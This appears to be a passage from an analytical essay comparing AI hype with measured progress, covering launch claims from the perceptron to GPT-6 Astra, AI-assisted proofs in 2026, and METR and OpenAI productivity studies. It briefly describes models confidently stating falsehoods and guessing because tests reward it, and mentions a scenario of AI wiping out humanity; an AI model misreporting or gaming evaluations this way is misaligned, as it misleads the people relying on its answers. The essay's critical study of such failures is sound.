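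The adoption figure is also higher than the early description of the curve would suggest. In 2003, Linden and Fenn expected almost no adoption at the peak and usually less than 5% at the start of the slope. Agents had reached 17% adoption only a year after Gartner placed them at the peak. Part of the mismatch may come from definitions, because an organisation can count as having deployed agents when only one department uses them. Companies can also start using a chatbot or an agent much faster than they could install the equipment that many earlier technologies required.

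### How expectations can fall while AI improves

Suppose an AI tool can reliably do 20% of the tasks in an office, and that this share rises by 10 percentage points every year. The managers' belief about the share follows a different path:

| Year | What the tool can do | What managers think it can do | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 80% | +50 |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | +10 |
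| 3 | 50% | 45% | −5 |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

An impressive demonstration in year 1 makes the managers far too optimistic. They then see the tool fail at ordinary work and become slightly too pessimistic by year 3. On a chart, their expectations would have a peak, a trough and a recovery, while the tool's ability would be a straight line.

If $C$ is capability and $H$ is the amount by which people overestimate it, expectations are $E = C + H$, and the change in them is

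$$\Delta E = \Delta C + \Delta H.$$

Expectations fall whenever the overestimate shrinks by more than capability grows. Between years 1 and 2, the tool's capability grows by 10 points but the overestimate shrinks by 40, so expectations fall by 30.

The managers could have had the same beliefs if the tool hadn't improved at all or had improved twice as fast. A chart of expectations alone, including its peak, therefore can't show how fast the technology is improving. The evidence that AI research has sped up is METR's measurement, whatever its weaknesses, and the excitement about AI research in November 2026 doesn't add to it.

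Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, began to rise faster in 2024, between generative AI's peak and trough on Gartner's hype cycle, so business expectations were cooling while measured progress was speeding up.

Those businesses may have been right to be disappointed, because they wanted reliable results in their own offices and the index measures test scores. Some of the obstacles had little to do with the models. BigDATAwire reported that only 43% of organisations told Gartner their data were ready for AI. A Financial Times column, *Generative AI's rapid journey through the 'hype cycle'*, argued that companies also had to change their culture and working practices to become more productive.

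A trough could still slow later progress by cutting off funding, as happened in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1990s. So far, spending has kept growing. Gartner projects worldwide AI spending of \$2.59 trillion for 2026, up 47% in a year, even as companies' technology chiefs have turned to smaller and more practical projects (Brandt, *Gartner*).

### Who gains from hype, and who gains from deflating it

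AI developers benefit from high expectations when they raise money or prepare to sell shares, because investors pay for future profits. According to the technology writer Bill Bennett, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the BBC that certain companies had somewhat overhyped AI in the 2010s and had an interest in doing so.

An investor's interest depends on what they already own. Linden and Fenn advised venture capitalists to buy into young companies before the peak and noted that they might want to sell some of those holdings when it arrives. Later investors may prefer the trough, when shares are fairly cheap. The press can attract readers in both periods, first with stories of how a technology will change the world and later with stories of expensive failures.

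Consultancies sell help with whatever their clients are excited or worried about. Lashinsky (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed "reassuring consultants offering enlightenment—for a fee, naturally" among the regular features of a technology trend. According to Cross, in *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, the consultancy PwC predicted that AI would add \$16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and its competitor McKinsey predicted \$13 trillion. For comparison, China's entire economy produced \$13 trillion in 2018.

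Gartner can profit from both enthusiasm and disappointment, because it sells advice to companies that are afraid of missing a technology and to companies that regret buying one. It produces more than 130 hype cycles a year, covering over 1,900 innovations. Its October 2026 summary recommends better controls on what AI systems do and cost, and offers clients help with choosing technology. This commercial interest is a reason to check how Gartner arrived at its figures on cancelled projects, though not a reason to reject them.

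Other people gain when expectations fall. A customer can negotiate a lower price for a product that looks overrated, and an established software company may keep clients who would otherwise have switched to AI. Investors who have bet against AI shares make money if the shares drop. Sceptical authors also need an audience, and a flat statement that AI has failed probably attracts more readers than a cautious one.

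### Are takeoff forecasts marketing?

Marcus said that material like *AI 2027* practically serves as marketing for AI companies. The claim has some merit, because a warning that a product may soon be able to do all of a company's research also implies that the product is extremely valuable. Prospect's *escaping the tech hype cycle* describes a further benefit to these companies, which is that the belief that technology determines society's future makes that future seem inevitable. An investor who thinks a takeoff is inevitable will want to own part of it, and a legislator may decide that resistance is pointless.

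Company statements deserve the most suspicion, especially those Anthropic made around its planned share sale. Outside forecasters have used Anthropic's data, partly through METR, so they aren't fully independent, even though Anthropic doesn't pay them for their forecasts.

But the AI Futures Project sells no models, and its members have argued for slower and more careful development. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, AI wipes out humanity after the leading company decides to keep racing, which would be a strange message for an advertisement. The project's November forecast also doesn't present a takeoff as inevitable, since it applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

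The project published later dates in December 2025, which is better evidence against the charge. Someone trying to promote AI companies would have had little reason to do that.

Commercial interest doesn't consistently predict who gives the earliest dates either. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, gives earlier dates than Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, which is the opposite of what one would expect if takeoff forecasts were mainly a sales technique. Researchers at AI companies tend to expect faster progress than academics, but they also know more about unreleased models.

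Forecasters with nothing to sell can also have motives for giving early dates. Someone who wants governments to slow AI development has a more urgent case if the danger is one year away than if it is twenty, and a nonprofit that works on AI risk may find it easier to raise donations. When a forecast is called marketing, readers have reason to check whose data it uses and whether its authors publish revisions that hurt their case, but an AI company's ability to profit from a forecast doesn't make it false.

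## What was claimed at major releases and what was found afterwards

Launch claims are easier to check than takeoff forecasts, because outsiders can often test a product within days of its release. Bold claims followed by corrections are much older than language models.

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network. He wrote that the world was about to witness a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, he also thought it possible to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. His evidence was a computer simulation that learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert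 proved that a single-layer perceptron can't learn some simple rules, such as "one input or the other, but not both". A perceptron with two inputs responds when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$. To give no response when both inputs are 0, it needs $\theta \geq 0$. To respond when only one input is 1, whichever it is, it needs both weights to be above $\theta$. The sum of the weights then also exceeds $\theta$, so the perceptron wrongly responds when both inputs are 1. Networks with more layers don't have this limit, and by 1986 researchers had a practical way to train them.

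IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM later marketed it for cancer care. Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017) reported that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas paid \$62 million for a Watson project, then put it on hold after an audit found spending problems and missed goals. The pause is weak evidence about Watson's accuracy, since Selanikio, in *The Shaming of Watson*, blames contracting irregularities, and IBM claimed that the system agreed with experts 90% of the time. The evidence against a separate product, Watson for Oncology, was stronger. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported that IBM had published no studies of how the product affected doctors or patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained internal documents describing unsafe and incorrect recommendations.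 The documents attributed these to training on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. Fortune (2018) noted that no patients were harmed. IBM rejected the account and replied that 230 hospitals used its products, which suggests that they sold well but doesn't show whether their recommendations were sound.

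### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 as a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It withheld the full version, warning that people could use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. As evidence of the model's abilities, OpenAI cited record scores on seven of eight tests of predicting text and published a story about English-speaking unicorns, which it had picked from ten attempts. It also reported that GPT-2 sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and wrote about fires burning under water.

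Nine months later, OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It had released larger and larger versions in stages so that it could watch for misuse. Many people remember this as a false alarm, but the lack of strong evidence of misuse over those nine months doesn't show that the monitoring was pointless.

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published a list of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. When asked how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and adds another, it answered five. Scott Alexander put the same questions to newer models in his 2022 post *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, and the models answered many correctly.

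GPT-3 followed in mid-2020 with 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) claimed that it could perform a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Readers correctly judged whether a short news article was written by the model or a person only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only about 9% of five-digit sums right.

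Users then posted examples of GPT-3 building simple web pages from a description, and expectations rose well beyond what the paper had shown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that July that the hype was "way too much". In August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples of GPT-3's failures in MIT Technology Review. In one, the prompt described a person adding a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinking it, and GPT-3 continued the story with the person dead.

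Current models answer both the arithmetic problems and the juice question correctly. Marcus reasonably replies that developers can train on published failures, so a correct answer to the juice question is little evidence that a model can answer other odd questions. That reply is weaker for arithmetic, because anyone can make up a sum that nobody has published.

### Galactica and ChatGPT

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a model trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts. Meta claimed it could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Galactica scored 68% on a test of recalling equations, compared with 49% for GPT-3. Within hours, scientists were posting references it had invented and an article it had written that presented a history of bears in space as fact. Meta took the public demonstration down after three days.

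OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later. It also made up facts, yet a million people signed up in five days. Much of the difference in reception came from what the two companies had promised. Meta offered Galactica to scientists as a way to organise knowledge, so an invented reference defeated its purpose. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and warned at launch that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers.

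People relied on ChatGPT despite the warning. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned ChatGPT's answers within a week of its release because too many were wrong. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm \$5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In this case, the inflated expectations came more from users than from the company.

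### GPT-4 and "Sparks of AGI"

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez pointed out that this comparison came from a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it. He estimated that the same answers would put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers, and only the 42nd on the essays.

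Eight days after the launch, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), which argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Their evidence was a long series of examples, such as GPT-4 writing code that drew a recognisable unicorn and explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests because the researchers had used an early version of GPT-4 that the public never received. Examples chosen by the experimenters also can't show how often a model fails.

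"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" covers GPT-4's limits better than its title suggests. Bubeck and colleagues gave the model random problems of the form $a \times b + c \times d$ with single-digit numbers, and it got 58% right. They attributed the errors to the way the model produces one word after another without planning ahead or going back. When they asked it to write out the steps, it got every problem right, even with numbers up to 40, which was a strong hint about how to get round the limit. About 18 months later, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which could go back and correct itself.

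### Google's Gemini video and Devin

In December 2023, Google published a video of its Gemini model apparently watching a person draw, play games and move objects around, and commenting in real time. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, reported a day later that Google had given the model still images and written prompts. In the video, Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors from silent hand movements, but Google had actually shown it three pictures together with the hint that it was a game. Google disclosed in a note under the video that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but not that it had used still images and written prompts.

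By December 2024, both OpenAI and Google offered products that could talk about live video, a year after Google's video had seemed to show Gemini doing so. The later products don't excuse the video, because a company deciding in 2023 what to build on Gemini needed to know what the model could do then.

The start-up Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer, though it reported that Devin fixed only 13.86% of a sample of real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench. The best earlier model, working without help, had fixed about 2%. Cognition also published a video of Devin working on a paid freelance job. Carl Brown, a programmer, reviewed the video in April and found that Devin hadn't done what the client asked and had spent some of its time fixing errors in its own code.

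Three researchers at the AI laboratory Answer.AI then used Devin for a month and described the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin succeeded at three of the 20 tasks they gave it, failed at 14 and had unclear results on the other three. It sometimes spent more than a day on an approach that could not work, and they couldn't predict which tasks it would manage.

Three successes in 20 tasks is 15%, close to the 13.86% that Cognition had published. The match is partly luck, since with so few tasks the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Still, the benchmark result was a better guide to the agent's performance than the job title "software engineer". By 2026, METR's time horizons suggested that agents could do much of a software engineer's work, at least where tests could check it.

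### GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. The company cited record benchmark scores and claimed that the model's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. Users were disappointed within a day. Some bars in the launch presentation's charts had the wrong height, and the software that chose between fast and slow versions of the model broke down. OpenAI had also suddenly removed GPT-4o. Infobae's *Sam Altman se disculpó por el lanzamiento "caótico" de GPT-6 Astra* (2026) recalls that this upset many users. The company soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

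Marcus called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Five days after the launch, Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. Both had a point about the launch, where people compared GPT-5 with the expectations its name had raised over two years. But GPT-5 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the record kept rising at about the same pace over the next year.

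OpenAI made larger claims for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, announcing a generational leap and the start of the "AGI era", according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that AGI had effectively arrived, although Sam Altman had called AGI an irrelevant marketing term days earlier. TuttoTech's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reproduces posts in which Altman wrote that OpenAI believed the model was the world's best for computer use, professional work, science, coding and cybersecurity.

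Customers' first problem was lack of access to the model. OpenAI released it first to companies in its cybersecurity programme, and subscribers who paid for early access had to wait. Altman apologised the next day. The delay lasted only days and was unrelated to the model's abilities.

Outsiders could test some of the capability claims more easily than others. Astra scored 100% on one hacking benchmark, up from its predecessor's 5.5%, but the public version refuses to write demonstration attacks, so ordinary customers can't check that result. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests, gave Astra a score of 62.7% on its ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness and 99.9% with another. Astra's score on the ECI was close to the existing trend. These results support the claim that Astra was among the best models available, but not the announcement of a new era.

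### From the Erdős claim to the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2025, OpenAI's researchers made an embarrassing claim about GPT-5 and the hundreds of problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which of these problems are open. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Mark Sellke first wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as GPT-5 having found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

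Bloom objected at once. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake. The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and repeated them as its own. That understates what GPT-5 did, because finding an old proof under different terminology is useful. The mathematician Terence Tao regarded literature searches as the most immediate use of AI in his field.

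Seven months later, the claim that AI could solve an open Erdős problem was true. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had resolved his unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had solved. Much larger claims followed that autumn:

| Result in 2026 | Announced | Outside checks | What was missing |
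|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | 8 September | Formal proof passes; mathematicians mostly accept it | A paper that people can follow |
| 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results (OpenAI) | 6 October | Uneven; formal proofs for many | Expert review of most papers |
| Kakeya conjecture; Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | 26 October | Experts were just beginning to study them | Independent confirmation |
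| Yang–Mills, existence part (OpenAI) | 26 October | Accepted by five physicists whom OpenAI chose | The written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | Dozens of outsiders reran the formal proof | An explanation of why it works |
| Stronger Navier–Stokes result (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | None reported | Part of the supporting computation |

The Riemann result is the most thoroughly checked. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Levent Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed within a day that the code compiled, that several independent checkers accepted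 it, and that it proved the standard version of the hypothesis.

Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person has to make sure that this statement is the real problem. The Lean community had used two separate tools to compare the statement with a definition that experts had already vetted, although Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it. A fault would now have to have escaped all the checking programs. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain of the proof.

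The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its delay in recognising the proof is therefore not a sign of doubt about the code.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that the standard equations for the flow of fluids can break down in finite time. Its Lean code compiles, but a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the code and the 166-page paper don't contain the same argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two. The code therefore doesn't verify the paper's argument, so anyone who wants to build on the paper has to check it separately.

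The status of the Yang–Mills result is less clear. The problem concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics, and OpenAI claims to have solved only the first half, which is to prove that the theory exists. The five physicists published about a million lines of Lean code and confirmed that it matched the problem. They had not released the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Outsiders can examine the code, so this is more than an announcement, but OpenAI assembled the committee that confirmed the match.

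The 722 manuscripts are the best guide to how often the model was wrong. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because a sign error in one had spoiled the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the true error rate is probably higher because few people could have read many of the papers by then. OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each of the 372 groups corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of them. Without the number of problems attempted,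 readers could have assumed a much higher success rate.

People still contributed a lot to the most famous results. Alpöge chose the overall approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. OpenAI set some 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at \$6–10 million. Tristan Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew of his and Alpöge's approach, which OpenAI denies. Experts had already expected Navier–Stokes to be the next prize problem to be solved. These results are much stronger evidence that AI can finish a very hard proof than that it can decide which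 unexplored subject is worth years of work.

### Limits that models have largely overcome

ARC-AGI-2 is the clearest example. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people in its test group had solved within two attempts. The puzzles were meant to expose a weakness in inferring unfamiliar rules from very few examples, which a model has to do even if it has memorised a great deal of text.

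The best model scored 3% on these puzzles in May 2025, and GPT-5 scored only about 10% that August. By September 2026 the best score was 95%, so the claim that models couldn't solve such puzzles, which was accurate in mid-2025, no longer held.

Part of the gain may come from developers practising on this type of puzzle, so a score of 95% doesn't establish that models learn every unfamiliar rule as well as people do. But it does disprove the claim that systems built on language models can't do this kind of reasoning at all. Other limitations in this category are GPT-2's incoherence, GPT-3's trouble with long sums and GPT-4's inability to do $a \times b + c \times d$ without written steps.

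### Limits that have shrunk but persist

Models still state falsehoods with confidence, though less often. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that ordinary tests encourage the habit. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that is 10% sure should guess. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $k$ points. Guessing then pays only if

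$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k},$$

where $p$ is the chance of being right. With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI illustrated this with two of its small models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older model scores slightly better on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

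Training a model to decline to answer can considerably reduce false statements, but the newer model was still wrong more often than it was right. The withdrawn mathematics papers show that false statements persisted in October 2026, even in a model that could settle open problems. Invented court citations also still turn up, but their number is a poor measure of the error rate because far more lawyers use AI now than in 2023.

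Agents have similarly become more reliable on long tasks, but they still often fail. Devin's three successes in 20 would be a poor result for a coding agent in 2026. OpenAI's agents, however, completed fewer than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. As agents improve, the jobs they struggle with get longer, and users keep giving them longer jobs.

### Where the limits are still marked

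METR found that models remain weakest on tasks where nobody can quickly tell a good judgement from a bad one, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Mathematicians have also criticised the mathematical papers. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own work, told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a colleague said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one of the October papers straight into the bin.

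With Lean, a model can immediately check every step of a proof, but there is no comparable tool for checking an explanation. An expert needs days or weeks to find out whether a paper has taught them anything. The same system produced a correct proof and an unreadable account of it for the same problem, which allows a very clean comparison of checkable and uncheckable work.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI was in a hurry and may have put little effort into making the paper readable. Buckmaster, who was also rushing, said his own heavily AI-influenced paper wasn't well written either. If the next large results come with clear papers that mathematicians didn't have to rewrite, this limit will look much weaker.

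### Errors in both directions

Launch claims have usually overstated a product's practical use more than its underlying capability. The Gemini video, Devin's job title and GPT-4's bar exam result all led people to imagine a product doing someone's work, when the evidence was a set of still images, a 14% benchmark score and an exam. Models could do roughly what the companies had implied about a year later for live video and two years later for coding. For a customer, a claim that is two years early is still wrong, but a forecaster who treated the exaggeration as proof that the ability was far away would have been less accurate.

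Confident claims about what models can't do become outdated even faster. In January 2022, Yann LeCun told Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could explain this. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. After the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another of the prize problems would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI, though one miss at 10% proves little.

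The sceptical statements that held up are less absolute than those that failed. In 2022, critics of Galactica complained that nobody could trust its references without checking them, and it is still wise to check the references a model gives. A claim that a model often gets something wrong also allows for some improvement, whereas a single success disproves the claim that it never gets it right.

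These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often launches disappoint, because all of them are famous. Suppose AI companies make 100 releases, of which 90 perform about as advertised, five fall far short and five turn out far better than critics expected. Writers remember the ten exceptions, and half of those are flops, although only one in 20 of all the releases was. People also quote the confident predictions that failed badly and forget the many dull ones that held up. The list here leaves out the routine updates released every few weeks between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which accounted for much of the measured progress of those 13 months.

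## What new models change in actual work

The most direct way to measure how much time AI saves people in their jobs is an experiment in which chance decides when they may use it. Benchmark scores and mathematical proofs don't measure this. METR ran a randomized experiment with programmers in the first half of 2025, and almost everyone, including the programmers, had predicted the result incorrectly.

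### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

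They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin toss, AI couldn't improve the result by producing wordier code or splitting one job into several. The measured effect was

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1,$$

and it came to +19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Tasks took longer when developers could use AI. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% corrects for that.

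Before the work, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they were fairly good at forecasting how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

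Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

A simple calculation shows how a tool that often works can still waste time. Suppose a task takes a developer time $t$ alone, and instructing the AI and checking its work takes $c$. If the result is usable with probability $p$, and the developer otherwise does the task by hand, the expected time with AI is

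$$c + (1-p)\,t.$$

This is less than $t$ only if $p > c/t$. Someone who knows a project very well needs little time to do a task alone, so $t$ is small, and an AI that lacks the project's unwritten knowledge has a low $p$. In the trial, developers lost more time on tasks they knew well, which fits a small $t$, and reported that AI missed context they took for granted, which fits a low $p$.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. They found no sign that unfamiliarity with the Cursor editor contributed to the slowdown, since developers didn't improve over their first 30 to 50 hours using it.

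The trial covered only 16 people, all working on mature projects with strict standards, and does not rule out large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code. The models it tested are long out of date. Its finding that the developers overestimated AI's benefit by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80) may have lasted better. Dividing the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 by 1.5 gives 2.7x, close to Thomas Kwa's estimate of 2.5x from code volume. But nobody knows whether people misjudge stronger tools by the same factor.

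### The follow-up and its missing tasks

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger version of the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The intervals for both estimates include zero, ranging from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

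The trial was missing some developers and tasks, which was a more serious problem than its wide intervals. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. METR had also reduced the pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour, which probably made more people drop out.

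For example, suppose a group has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI saves no time on 70 of them and 60% of the time on the other 30. The true saving is 18%. If the developers hold back 20 of the tasks that AI helps with, the experimenters see 80 tasks and measure a saving of 7.5%.

The time records had become unreliable too, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data very weak evidence of how much faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest "material acceleration" from newer models.

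*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to account for the missing tasks and developers. It used assumptions chosen to favour AI and estimated a speedup of about 20%. That is a plausible generous estimate for the tools of late 2025, but it doesn't show how useful the models of late 2026 are. A new trial is harder to run because developers are reluctant to work without AI. METR has considered assigning each developer to work with or without AI on all tasks, but expects even fewer to agree to that.

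### OpenAI's records of its own research

AI companies can study far more work than METR could, without asking anyone to give up AI. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported how often its coding agents completed research tasks on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

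These estimates were made largely by AI. In its September report, OpenAI said that an AI agent, which it called an "agentic classifier", judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI measured a task's length by an estimate of how long a person would need, and it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 35 fail and 25 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 53%, although the true rate could be anything from 40% to 65%.

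The September figures also counted tasks in which a person stepped in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

Success varied widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with figures from its November report, as cited in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows cover broader categories than others.

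| Kind of work | Success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret. If half of an agent's tasks are monitoring and half are serving code, it succeeds on 52%. If monitoring rises to 70% of its tasks, it succeeds on 63%, even though it hasn't improved at either. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate might explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Its September report found that monitoring and technical help had grown especially fast since January,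 which would raise the success rate because agents do best at those tasks. But researchers were also handing over longer and more ambitious tasks, which would lower it.

A success rate also weights every task equally. Agents fail at three quarters of the tasks that involve serving code, yet OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The savings from one good change to software that runs on hundreds of thousands of chips can cover the cost of many failed attempts.

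### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. In a separate question about their team's computing power, the median was 30%.

Those answers imply a modest uplift. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents multiply the value of the staff by 1.67. The answer about computing power implies an uplift of only 1.34x, which by Redwood Research's formula would offset the slowdown in algorithmic progress from losing 30% of a team's compute. Ryan Greenblatt's outside estimate for a different company, 1.7x, is much closer to these figures than the 12x from Anthropic's Slack polls. However, the staff may have assumed they could fall back on older agents, in which case their answers measure only the advantage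 of the newest agents over older ones.

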